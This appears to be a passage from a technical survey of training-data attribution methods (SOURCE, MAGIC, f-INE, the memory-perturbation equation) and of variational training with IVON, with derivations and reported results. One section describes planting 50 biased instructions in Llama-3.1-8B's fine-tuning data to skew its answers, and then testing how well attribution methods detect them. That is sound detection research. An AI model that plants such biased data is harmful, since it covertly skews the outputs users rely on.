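Along the flattest direction, 100 steps produce only 1% of the change that the undamped formula predicts. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, has almost the same effect as limiting training to 100 steps, so damping accounts for the limited length of training as well as improving numerical stability. The last column shows that an example from an early stage affects the final network mainly through flat directions, because later training erases its effect along steep ones.

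SOURCE approximates the curvature with EK-FAC and averages over possible batch orders, with the starting parameters fixed. Bae and colleagues used three segments with two checkpoints in each, which takes six times the computation of EK-FAC influence functions. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, which reduces this to three times.

They computed the LDS from 100 random subsets, retraining 5 to 100 times on each, for regression, image classification, text classification and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on every task. When they averaged each method's scores over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. For all the methods, the correlation dropped sharply when only one example was removed before retraining.

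SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the influence formula's assumptions fail. In one test, small networks were trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, though they had done better than it on networks trained for longer. In another test, networks were trained on one set of images and then on a second, and the methods estimated how the first set affected the final network. SOURCE can treat the two stages as separate segments, while influence functions have to treat both sets as if the network had learned them together. In most of these tests, SOURCE with one training run beat the other methods with ten. This evidence comes from small image and regression models, and GPT-2 was the only language model that generated text.

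### MAGIC: predicting one particular run

SOURCE estimates an average effect, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask how one particular network would have differed if its training data had changed but everything else, including the starting parameters and batch order, had stayed the same.

When training is random, the expected squared error of a prediction is the squared error in predicting the average outcome plus the variance between runs. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance is 0.0025. A method that misses the average by 0.01 adds only 0.0001, so 96% of its expected squared error comes from training noise. Fixing the seed removes the noise and leaves only the 0.0001.

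MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every example's weight. It works backwards through training and recomputes most of the earlier states instead of storing them. For T training steps, this takes on the order of T + T log T steps, and the number of stored states grows as log T. In practice, one query takes three to five times the computation of training the model. Each query needs its own backward pass, so a thousand queries would take as much computation as several thousand training runs. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, but their running time hardly grows with the number of queries.

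Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and computed the LDS. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, when 1% of the images were removed at a time, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom trained only a small set of parameters added to Gemma-2B (a LoRA adapter), so this result concerns the roughly 300,000 fine-tuning examples and not the pretraining text. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure.

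These scores aren't comparable with the 0.6 that ASTRA reached on the same type of image network, because ASTRA's test removed half the data and averaged over seeds. Testing on a single seed also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because even a perfect prediction of the average effect could be a poor prediction of the effect for one seed.

The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing data is a linear approximation. MAGIC's LDS falls when the subsets leave out more data, for instance 20%. The approximation also requires smooth training, where a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust theirs. For the language models, they added a small constant inside a square root in Adam, a common optimiser that scales each parameter's steps separately. Training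 can also be run for a few hundred steps first and the result treated as the starting point, but then the method can't measure the effect of the data in those steps.

Later work has tried to address some of these difficulties. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the influences on many queries together. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that, over a full training run, the quantity MAGIC carries backwards can become too large for the computer to represent (overflow).

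### Influence on a distribution of networks

With a fixed seed, influence describes how the data affect one network. Someone about to train one or more new networks needs to know how the data affect the range of possible results. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as a difference between the distribution of some output over random training runs that include the example and the distribution over runs that leave it out.

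The difference can be between the means, which is the average effect that the LDS tests, or between the variances. It can also be a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

One of these measures can be zero when another is not. If the second loss in the two-parameter model is instead ½(θ₁ − 2)², training on both examples always ends at (2, 2). Without the second example, and with the same random starting values as before, θ₁ still averages 2, but its variance is 0.5. The second example has no influence on the mean, but the networks all reach the same parameters only because of it. The Wasserstein distance, in the version that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, is 0.71.

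Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, but a different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that second point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would make a network's output less variable, and retraining without those images confirmed the prediction. They were not the images that most affected the mean.

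To estimate such changes without retraining, they train several networks on the full data, use unrolling or the influence formula to predict how each network's parameters would change, and compare the outputs before and after that change. They consider leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy" as a test. They report that common attribution methods approximate the distribution after removal well, even when these methods fail to predict individual retrained networks.

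### When unrolling leads to the influence formula

The usual derivation of the influence formula assumes that training finds the only minimum of the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the formula can also be the limit of unrolled differentiation when the loss is non-convex and has many minima. Their conditions are:

- The example's gradient and the Hessian of the training loss are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters and r stay bounded during training.
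- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this.
- The run converges to local minima and not to a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. At a saddle, r diverges.
- At those minima, the example's gradient has no component along directions with zero curvature, and the other curvatures are not arbitrarily close to zero.
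- Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, started near the minima, converges to them fast enough.

Under these conditions, r approaches −H⁺∇ℓ(z, θ*) plus a component along the flat directions. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, which inverts the non-zero curvatures and leaves the zero ones at zero. Different runs may reach different minima, and the result holds separately at each one.

The result holds in the limit of infinitely many training steps and gives no rate of convergence. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001 and a constant gradient, a million steps of sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to only about 14.4, and r reaches 1.4% of its limit. Training that stops early, or keeps its step size constant, can therefore remain far from the influence formula. The formula also leaves out the flat component, which depends on the path that training took and need not converge.

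The limit is also still a derivative, so it can differ from the effect of removing an example. In both versions of the two-parameter model, the limit is zero for the second example, but removing that example lowers the average θ₁ by 1 in one version and raises the variance of θ₁ by 0.5 in the other.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on a small network that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the predictions from unrolling and from the influence formula had a correlation of about 90%, and smaller steps brought them closer together. The outputs hardly depended on the flat directions, so the missing component made little difference. This supports using the formula for a small network trained for a long time, but a large language model may be much further from the limit.

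A second theorem in the paper replaces training with random sampling, in which parameters with a lower loss are more probable. When the sampling concentrates on the lowest points of the loss, the influence formula gives the best small shift of each sample for approximating the distribution with the reweighted example. The theorem also requires the example to have the same loss at all of these points, which excludes examples whose reweighting would make some of these points more likely than others.

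### f-INE: influence as a hypothesis test

Comparing whole distributions does not settle which training example is more influential. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who plans to train once would prefer to remove the first, while someone who plans to train many times and keep the best network would prefer to remove the second.

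Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell from a network's results whether a given example, or group of examples, was in its training data. A test for this can give a false alarm when the data were present, or it can miss their removal. Lowering one error rate usually raises the other. If the results with and without the data follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the distance μ between the curves determines this trade-off, and μ is used as the influence score. In the earlier example, with an effect of 0.01 and noise of 0.05, μ is 0.2, and a test that allows 5% false alarms would miss the removal 93% of the time. With a μ of 2.64, it would miss the removal 16% of the time.

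Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The bell curves are an idealisation, which Panda and colleagues justify with a theorem resembling the central limit theorem: when training consists of many similar small steps, the combined trade-off approaches the one for bell curves. Their algorithm, f-INE, estimates μ from a single run as follows:

1. At each of many checkpoints, draw a random batch, add the examples in question, and compute the average dot product of their gradients with the query's gradient.
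2. Do the same for a batch without those examples.
3. Subtract the corresponding value from a second network, trained alongside the first, to reduce the correlation between checkpoints.
4. Collect the values with and without the examples, try every threshold for separating the two sets, and keep the largest μ in absolute value.

f-INE's computation grows with the number of epochs, examples and parameters in the same way as TracIn's. However, the network trains on all the data, and f-INE leaves out the examples being scored only when it compares gradients. It uses variation between checkpoints in place of variation between training runs, so the score doesn't directly measure the effect of retraining without those examples.

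To test f-INE on a language model, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to a clean instruction dataset and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it, then did the same for abortion. The biased data made the models choose negative answers more often. For Biden, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the biased instructions in the top 20% of the dataset. LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities, ranked 44% there, and a random ranking would place 20% there. Relative to their size, the scores from f-INE also varied 64% less than those from LESS over three training runs, on average over the full dataset.

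One biased training example paired a request for a story about Biden's childhood with a subtly negative response. The example's gradient similarities were close to normal on average but very high at a few checkpoints, so f-INE ranked it in the top 10% while LESS missed it. This supports looking beyond the average when searching for planted data. But on mislabelled MNIST images, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn.

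### Variable effects and uncertain estimates

Lower variation between runs doesn't make an influence score correct. In the experiment on three digits with random starting parameters, Nguyen and colleagues also tested a score that compares only the directions of two gradients. Its p-values averaged 0.003, against 0.331 for retraining. They call this score overconfident because it was almost the same in every run, although the real effect varied.

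Uncertainty about the model means that the same data can produce different networks, so an example's effect may vary from run to run. Uncertainty about the influence estimate means not knowing how far a score is from the effect it is supposed to measure, for instance because of too few runs, a poor approximation of the curvature, or a linear approximation over too large a change. With 5,000 runs on each side, the estimated average effect of 0.01 would have a standard error of 0.001, but the query's loss would still vary by 0.05 between runs. Fixing the seed removes MAGIC's uncertainty about the model, but its estimates still get worse as more data are removed.

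When Nguyen and colleagues used influence scores to search for mislabelled images, the number they found varied widely with the network used to compute the scores. Averaging the scores over 50 sampled networks gave a single ranking that didn't depend on the choice of network. Training many networks takes a lot of compute, which is one reason to learn a distribution over parameters in a single run. However, a distribution around one solution doesn't cover the different solutions that separate runs can reach.

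## Training a network as a distribution over parameters

Variational learning searches for a good distribution Q over the parameters θ, whereas ordinary training searches for a single good value. Q is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each parameter. With this choice, a network with a million parameters has two million numbers to learn. Each draw from Q sets every parameter and gives a slightly different network.

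### The variational objective

In the form used by Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, training minimises

κ E_Q[ℓ̄(θ)] + KL(Q ‖ P).

Here ℓ̄ is the average training loss, P is the prior, and κ is the effective sample size, which many papers write as λ. The standard choice is κ = n, which turns the first term into the expected total loss.

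The first term is the average loss of networks drawn from Q. Minimizing it alone would shrink every standard deviation to zero, because moving away from a minimum raises the loss. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over θ drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals the prior P and large when Q is much narrower than P.

In the three-number model, let Q have mean m and variance v. The expected total loss is 7 + 1.5(m − 3)² + 1.5v. With a nearly flat prior, the divergence is −½ log v plus a constant. The sum is lowest at m = 3 and v = 1/3, which is the exact posterior. In general, when κ = n, the objective equals the divergence of Q from the posterior plus a constant, so minimising it over all distributions would give the posterior. A Gaussian Q can't match a network's posterior, and it usually settles around a single minimum.

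Variational learning can also lead to a different minimum from ordinary training. Suppose one minimum has a total loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a total loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1. The best Gaussian at each has a variance v of one over the curvature, so the noise adds 0.5 to the expected loss at both. The term −½ log v adds 2.3 at the sharp minimum and 0 at the flat one. The variational objective is therefore 2.8 at the sharp minimum and 1 at the flat one, so variational learning favors the flat minimum despite its higher loss.

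The effective sample size κ controls how wide Q is. In the three-number model, the average loss has a curvature of 1, so the variance of Q is v = 1/κ. Setting κ to 300 gives the same variance as having a hundred copies of each number. The ratio n/κ is called the temperature. When κ is greater than n, Q is "colder", or narrower, than the posterior.

Researchers often choose κ to improve performance. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (Abdennadher and Garner, 2026) used κ = n, but *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) set it to 10 million for about 8,100 training questions. This makes the variances roughly 1,200 times smaller than κ = n would for the same curvature. For language models, *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) notes that the effective number of examples may be unclear. The absolute size of a learned variance is therefore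 hard to interpret without knowing κ.

### Other ways to get a spread

| Approach | Result | Source of the spread | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | One value of θ | None | No uncertainty about the parameters |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around the trained θ | Curvature measured after training | Uses the curvature at one point |
| Sampling | Many values of θ | A random walk that spends more time where the posterior is higher | Very slow for large networks |
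| Ensemble | Several separate networks | Different starting parameters and batch orders | One training run per network |
| Variational learning | Usually a Gaussian around one solution | Learned during training | Restricted shape; noisier training |

Sampling comes closest to the true posterior if it runs for long enough. For a 2021 competition, the organisers used hundreds of specialised processors to approximate the posterior and compute reference predictions, then judged entries by how closely their predictions matched these. Shen and colleagues report that an early version of their variational optimiser won both tracks. The winning entry combined several separately trained Gaussians, so it was partly an ensemble.

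### The Bayesian learning rule

Early variational methods, such as Bayes by Backprop (Blundell et al., 2015), ran ordinary gradient descent on the means and standard deviations. Gradient descent treats a shift of 0.1 in a mean as equally large whatever the standard deviation is. But that shift hardly changes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, while it moves one with a standard deviation of 0.01 by ten standard deviations. The natural gradient corrects for this by dividing the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as its parameters change. For the mean of a Gaussian, the Fisher information is 1/σ², so the natural gradient is σ² times the ordinary one.

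The Bayesian learning rule, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Khan and Rue, uses natural gradients to update the whole distribution. For one parameter, let s = 1/σ² be the precision and let f(θ) = κℓ̄(θ) − log P(θ). The objective is E_Q[f] minus the entropy of Q, which measures Q's spread.

The rule takes steps of size ρ in the Gaussian's "natural parameters", sm and −s/2. In these coordinates, the natural gradient is simply the ordinary gradient with respect to the averages of θ and θ² under Q. The entropy term contributes the natural parameters themselves, so each step shrinks them by a factor of 1 − ρ. For the rest, we need two facts about Gaussians: E_Q[f] changes at a rate of E_Q[f′] as m grows, and at a rate of ½E_Q[f″] as the variance grows. Converting these rates to the two averages gives

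s_new = (1 − ρ)s + ρE_Q[f″(θ)]

s_new m_new = (1 − ρ)sm − ρ(E_Q[f′(θ)] − mE_Q[f″(θ)]).

The terms containing m on the right of the second equation add up to s_new m. Dividing by s_new leaves

m_new = m − ρE_Q[f′(θ)]/s_new.

The precision is thus a running average of the expected curvature, and the mean moves against the expected gradient divided by that precision. In the three-number model with a flat prior, κ = 3, ρ = 0.5 and starting values m = 0 and s = 1, the first step gives s = 2 and m = 2.25. The second gives s = 2.5 and m = 2.7, and both continue towards 3. With ρ = 1, the rule becomes Newton's method, so both reach 3 in one step.

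The updates stop when the expected gradient is zero and the precision equals the expected curvature. Averaging over Q matters when the loss isn't quadratic. For example, if the total loss is θ⁴ and the prior is flat, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so a Laplace approximation has no finite variance. Under a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v, the expected curvature is 12v. Setting this equal to the precision, 1/v, gives v = 0.289. The exact posterior variance is 0.338.

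### IVON step by step

Training a large network this way requires estimates of the expected gradient and curvature that take little extra computation. An earlier method squared every example's gradient separately, which roughly doubled the computation needed for training. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimiser introduced by Shen and colleagues, estimates the curvature from the random noise it has already added to the parameters. It builds on the improved Bayesian learning rule (iBLR), which Lin and colleagues developed to keep precisions positive.

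Each training step does the following for every parameter at once:

1. Draw θ = m + σz, where z is standard normal noise.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the average loss on a batch at θ. This takes one ordinary backward pass.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
4. Update a running average g of the gradients, as Adam does, and a much slower running average h of the curvature estimates.
5. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate, δ is the weight decay that stands in for the prior, and ḡ is g corrected for having started at zero.
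6. Set σ = 1/√(κ(h + δ)).

The third step works because the gradient increases with a parameter wherever the loss curves upward. The average loss in the three-number model has a gradient of θ − 3. With m = 2 and σ = 0.5, noise of z = 1 gives θ = 2.5, a gradient of −0.5 and a curvature estimate of −1. Noise of z = −1 gives θ = 1.5, a gradient of −1.5 and an estimate of 3. The two estimates average to 1, the true curvature. For any smooth loss, the average of ĥ over many Gaussian draws approaches the expected second derivative.

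The estimate also works for losses with corners, where the ordinary second derivative can be misleading. For the loss |θ| with m = 0, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, but the average of ĥ is 0.8/σ.

A single estimate can be far off and even negative, so h has to change slowly. The weight β₂ that each update gives to the old h is typically around 0.99999, which amounts to averaging over about 100,000 steps. To keep h + δ positive, the update is

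h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).

This multiplies h + δ by 1 + d + ½d², where d = (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h)/(h + δ). That factor is at least ½, however negative ĥ is.

On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues compared this estimate with two alternatives in the same optimiser. A small ResNet-20 reached 92.6% accuracy with IVON's estimate and 92.4% with the separately squared gradients, which needed nearly twice the memory. Squaring the gradient of the whole batch avoided the extra memory but gave only 88.8%.

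### What a learned variance measures

When κ = n and weight decay is small, σ is approximately the distance a weight can move before the total loss rises by ½. With 50,000 examples, a weight whose average loss has a curvature of 0.5 has a σ of 0.0063. If the curvature is 0.0005, σ is 0.2. The second weight can move about 30 times as far for the same damage, so the network is much less sensitive to it. (This assumes that the other weights don't move to compensate, since a separate variance for each weight ignores such links.)

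Under the same approximation, deleting a weight, which moves it from m to zero, raises the total loss by about ½(m/σ)². The ratio |m|/σ is the weight's signal-to-noise ratio. If both weights above equal 0.1, deleting the first raises the loss by 125 and deleting the second raises it by 0.125, although pruning by size would treat them alike. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues used this ratio to prune a classifier of handwritten digits and removed most of its weights with little loss of accuracy. This doesn't establish that σ is accurate, because pruning tests only the order of the ratios, and many weights with a low ratio are close to zero anyway.

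A learned variance can also mostly reflect its initial value. IVON starts every h at the same constant, h₀, and with β₂ = 0.99999 this constant still makes up about 90% of h after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) fine-tuned language models with IVON for two passes over about two million examples, after which fewer than 8% of the h values differed from h₀ by more than 10%. Nearly all the weights therefore had almost the same σ, so the variances contained little information about which weights mattered.

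Results on merging are more encouraging. Merging combines several fine-tuned networks, giving more weight to parameters with high curvature. Shen and colleagues merged five RoBERTa text classifiers and got an average accuracy of 94.0% using IVON's h, compared with 93.9% using curvature measured in an extra pass over the data. They didn't report a merge with equal weights in this comparison, so it's hard to know how much the curvature contributed. They also used the learned variances to score a network's sensitivity to individual training images.

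### Accuracy, calibration and cost

A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 80% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 80%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's accuracy and the probability it assigns to its answers. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy reported by Shen and colleagues in per cent, followed by the calibration error. AdamW is Adam with separate weight decay, and SGD is stochastic gradient descent. IVON can predict with the mean parameters alone or average the predictions of 64 sampled networks.

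| Network and data | AdamW | SGD | IVON, mean | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.2 / 0.066 | 76.6 / 0.038 | 77.3 / 0.035 | 77.5 / 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 64.1 / 0.278 | 74.5 / 0.113 | 74.5 / 0.152 | 75.1 / 0.021 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 0.074 | 91.9 / 0.040 | 92.5 / 0.034 | 92.7 / 0.008 |

SGD is the fairer comparison, because AdamW probably overfitted the smaller datasets. IVON is less than one percentage point more accurate than SGD but much better calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration comes from averaging predictions over posterior samples. On CIFAR-100, IVON's mean parameters were worse calibrated than SGD's, but averaging over 64 samples cut the calibration error by a factor of seven. This requires 64 forward passes per prediction. An ensemble of five SGD networks was more accurate than IVON on CIFAR-10, at 93.6%, although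 its calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.014.

Good calibration is evidence that predictions vary by a sensible amount across the sampled networks. It doesn't show that each weight has the right variance, because many sets of variances can produce similar predictions.

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. IVON gave lower perplexity than AdamW, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. It fell from 18.1 to 17.9 with 125 million parameters, from 14.5 to 14.1 with 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 with 773 million. They took AdamW's settings from earlier work but searched for IVON's on a smaller model, which may account for some of the difference. Fine-tuning gave a weaker result. On eight language tasks, a DeBERTa model with 440 million parameters averaged 91.1 with IVON and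 90.7 in their own AdamW runs. The published AdamW scores average 91.4, but they couldn't reproduce them.

IVON took no longer than AdamW to train ResNet-20. It took about a fifth longer on GPT-2, needing 18.5 hours instead of 15 for the smallest model and 44.7 instead of 37.5 for the next size up. Shen and colleagues suggest that the sampling step and unoptimised code may be responsible.

IVON also has more ways to fail. When they started ResNet-20 with h₀ = 0.001, which makes the initial noise large, its accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. With h₀ between 0.1 and 5, accuracy stayed above 92%. They warn that training can become unstable if β₂ is as low as 0.9999, and that IVON doesn't work well with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks.

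### Training with IVON in 2026

Several groups have since used IVON on other tasks, and *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts it to differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one example. Chen fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about audio, with ten seeds per method. Accuracy rose from 80.5% with AdamW to 81.0% with IVON, and the calibration error fell from 15.7% to 9.5% with eight sampled networks. Using four samples or fewer could be worse than using the mean alone. Chen puts the overhead at about 1%, but trained only a small LoRA adapter, so there were few parameters to sample. The learned distribution covers only the adapter, so it can't be used to measure how sensitive the model is to its pretrained weights.

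IVON did less well on a task where generalisation comes late. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and compared IVON with a Laplace approximation of the last layer. With both methods, the disagreement between sampled networks dropped sharply when the transformer began to generalise. But on the hardest test, which combined unseen tasks with unseen inputs, the Laplace networks succeeded in more configurations. Because the Laplace approximation comes after ordinary training, this difference probably reflects how well the two training methods found a general solution rather than the quality of their uncertainty estimates. The study used only four seeds per configuration.

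Venkatkrishna and colleagues used the learned noise for exploration in reinforcement learning. In the standard method, GRPO, a model generates a group of answers to each maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing. Their best variant draws four networks from Q and generates four answers with each, so that the group of sixteen is more varied. The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 43.0 to 44.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and from 45.4 to 46.9 for a Qwen model of the same size. The standard errors were about 0.5 and 0.4, so the evidence is stronger for Qwen. Training took about 1.5 times as long, mostly because existing software is built to generate answers with a single model.

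The score depended heavily on the amount of noise. The Olmo model scored 44.0 with κ = 10⁹, but training collapsed and the score was zero with 10⁸, and the score was 41.4 with 10¹⁰, below ordinary GRPO. Starting from the h learned in the earlier fine-tuning was not clearly better than starting from a constant, which is unsurprising given how little h had changed. Replacing IVON's noise with fixed noise of the same overall size for every weight lowered the score below GRPO's, so adapting the noise during reinforcement learning seemed to help. These experiments show that nearby networks can produce useful variety, but they don't test whether Q resembles the posterior, especially since κ was tuned for the task.

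IVON's worst result comes from a very small network. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, fitted a regression network with 83 weights to 200 data points, using all the data in every step. They tried 160 combinations of learning rate, β₂ and δ, though the paper also gives this number as 128 and as 54. Only 26 combinations reached a reasonable training loss. They ran the best one on 20 new datasets for 500 steps each, and IVON diverged on 14 of them. On the other six, its median loss outside the range of the training data was 2.11, compared with 0.79 for their own method on all 20.

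This shows that good settings for IVON on one dataset may not transfer to another, even one from the same kind of source. It's weaker evidence about IVON in general. The chosen β₂ was 0.9999, the highest value in the search, which Shen and colleagues had warned about, and the search didn't vary h₀. With that β₂, the initial constant still makes up 95% of h after 500 steps, so even the runs that didn't fail had little time to learn their variances. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, but its published algorithm estimates curvature differently, so their implementation may differ from it.

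On the same task, a diagonal Laplace approximation had a median loss of 0.77 over 20 datasets, about as good as the paper's own method, so the Gaussian posterior was not the obstacle. For a network this small, one can compute the exact Hessian after ordinary training and avoid IVON's noisy estimates.

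## Sensitivity read from a variational posterior: the memory-perturbation equation

If we know the exact posterior over the parameters θ, we can remove a training example by dividing the posterior by the example's likelihood, which is its probability under each value of θ, and rescaling to get the posterior for the remaining data. Variational training gives only an approximate posterior, but Nickl and colleagues derived the memory-perturbation equation (MPE) to estimate the effect of a removal in a similar way.

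### Removing an example by subtraction

Take the regression on the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 5) again, with noise of variance 1 and a flat prior. As a function of the slope θ, the likelihood of a point (x, y) is proportional to

exp(xyθ − ½x²θ²).

Multiplying the likelihoods adds their exponents, which gives 20θ − ½ · 14θ². A Gaussian with mean m and precision s has the exponent smθ − ½sθ², so the posterior has precision 14 and mean 20/14, which is the fitted slope.

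| | Precision s | Precision times mean, sm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three points | 14 | 20 | 1.429 |
| Contribution of (3, 5) | 9 | 15 | |
| Without (3, 5) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Contribution of (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | |
| Without either | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both means exactly match the results of retraining, unlike the influence function's estimates. The points' contributions to the natural parameters, sm and −s/2, are additive, but their effects on the mean are not.

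The same subtraction works in any conjugate model, where the prior and the likelihoods have the same exponential form as functions of the parameter. For a coin with an unknown chance of heads and a flat prior on that chance, 7 heads and 3 tails give a Beta(8, 4) posterior, whose mean is 0.667. Removing one head leaves Beta(7, 4), whose mean is 0.636.

### From Bayes' rule to network training

A network's likelihoods aren't Gaussian functions of its parameters, so their exact contributions can't be subtracted from a Gaussian Q. However, the Bayesian learning rule, on which IVON is based, builds Q from simpler contributions. It updates the natural parameters λ by

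λ_new = (1 − ρ)λ − ρ Σⱼ g̃ⱼ(λ),

where g̃ⱼ is the natural gradient of example j's expected loss under Q, and the prior counts as one more term in the sum. This has the same form as Bayes' rule in a conjugate model, with example j contributing −ρg̃ⱼ to the natural parameters. Removing a set M of examples means subtracting their contributions, which amounts to adding back their natural gradients:

λ̂ − λ = ρ Σ_{j∈M} g̃ⱼ(λ).

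This is the MPE. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the current Q, so computing it requires no retraining. Nickl and colleagues expect a few examples with large natural gradients to account for most of a model's sensitivity. They think of these examples as the model's memory, which gives the equation its name.

At convergence, the update leaves λ unchanged, so λ = −Σⱼg̃ⱼ. Each example therefore contributes the full −g̃ⱼ to λ, which is why the step size ρ is usually set to 1 in the MPE. In a conjugate model, g̃ⱼ doesn't depend on λ, so the MPE with ρ = 1 is exact. In a neural network, removing one example also changes the natural gradients of the others, and the MPE omits this change.

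Unlike the influence function, the MPE doesn't need a gradient of zero, so it can also be used before training has converged. But the choice of ρ then matters. In the three-number model, two steps of the learning rule with ρ = 0.5, starting from m = 0 and s = 1, gave a mean of 2.7. Here are three ways to remove the 6 at that point:

| | sm | s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1, 2 and 6 | 6.75 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
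| Retrained for two steps without the 6 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.286 |
| MPE with ρ = 0.5 | 3.75 | 2 | 1.875 |
| MPE with ρ = 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

After two steps, the 6 has made 75% of its eventual contribution. The MPE with ρ = 0.5 removes only the 50% from the last step. With ρ = 1, it removes 100%, including the 25% that the model hasn't learned yet.

### The Gaussian case

For a Gaussian Q with one parameter, the natural gradient of example j's expected loss has two parts, E_Q[ℓⱼ′] − mE_Q[ℓⱼ″] and ½E_Q[ℓⱼ″]. Adding them back with ρ = 1 gives

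ŝ = s − E_Q[ℓⱼ″]

ŝm̂ = sm + E_Q[ℓⱼ′] − mE_Q[ℓⱼ″].

The terms containing m on the right of the second equation add up to ŝm, so

m̂ − m = E_Q[ℓⱼ′]/ŝ.

Removing an example therefore moves the mean by the example's expected gradient divided by the precision of the remaining data. For the third regression point this is −2.143/5 = −0.429, as before. With many parameters, the precision is a matrix S, and the change is Ŝ⁻¹E_Q[∇ℓⱼ]. (These are changes on removal, so their sign is opposite to that of the influence.)

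Cook's 1977 result for linear regression follows without approximation because the exact posterior is Gaussian and its precision is the Hessian. Every loss is also quadratic, so the average of a gradient over Q equals its value at the mean.

The influence function for networks follows from the same equation, but it takes two approximations and an infinitesimal change in weight:

1. Use a Laplace approximation for Q, centred on the trained parameters and with the Hessian there as its precision.
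2. Replace the averages over Q with the gradient and Hessian at the trained parameters.
3. Change the example's weight only infinitesimally, so that Ŝ becomes S. The result is H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ.

For practical use, Nickl and colleagues recommend S⁻¹∇ℓⱼ, with the gradient taken at the mean of Q or at a random draw from it. To save computation, they use S instead of Ŝ even when removing an example completely. In the regression, this gives −0.153, the same estimate as the influence function. If the gradient is also taken at the mean, the practical measure differs from the influence function only in where the precision comes from, so it can improve on the influence function only through a better S.

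A learned precision can help where the Hessian is uninformative. For the earlier total loss θ⁴, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the influence function is undefined, but the best Gaussian has a precision of 3.46. If we add an example with loss θ and small weight ε, the MPE predicts that the mean of the best Gaussian moves by −0.289ε. This is exact to first order, although the match depends on the symmetry of the loss.

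### Losses with corners

Averaging over Q also removes the need for a differentiable loss. The expected loss is smooth in m even if the loss has a corner, so one can use the gradient of the expected loss in place of the expected gradient.

For example, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − θ) is zero when θ is above 1. If Q has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 31% of draws from Q fall below 1, where the slope is −1, so the expected loss has a slope of −0.31. Multiplying this by the variance of 0.04 gives an estimated change of −0.012 in the mean when the example is removed. The ordinary gradient at the mean is zero, so using it instead would give an estimate of no change. If the mean were 2, almost no draws would fall below 1, and the estimate from Q would also be practically zero.

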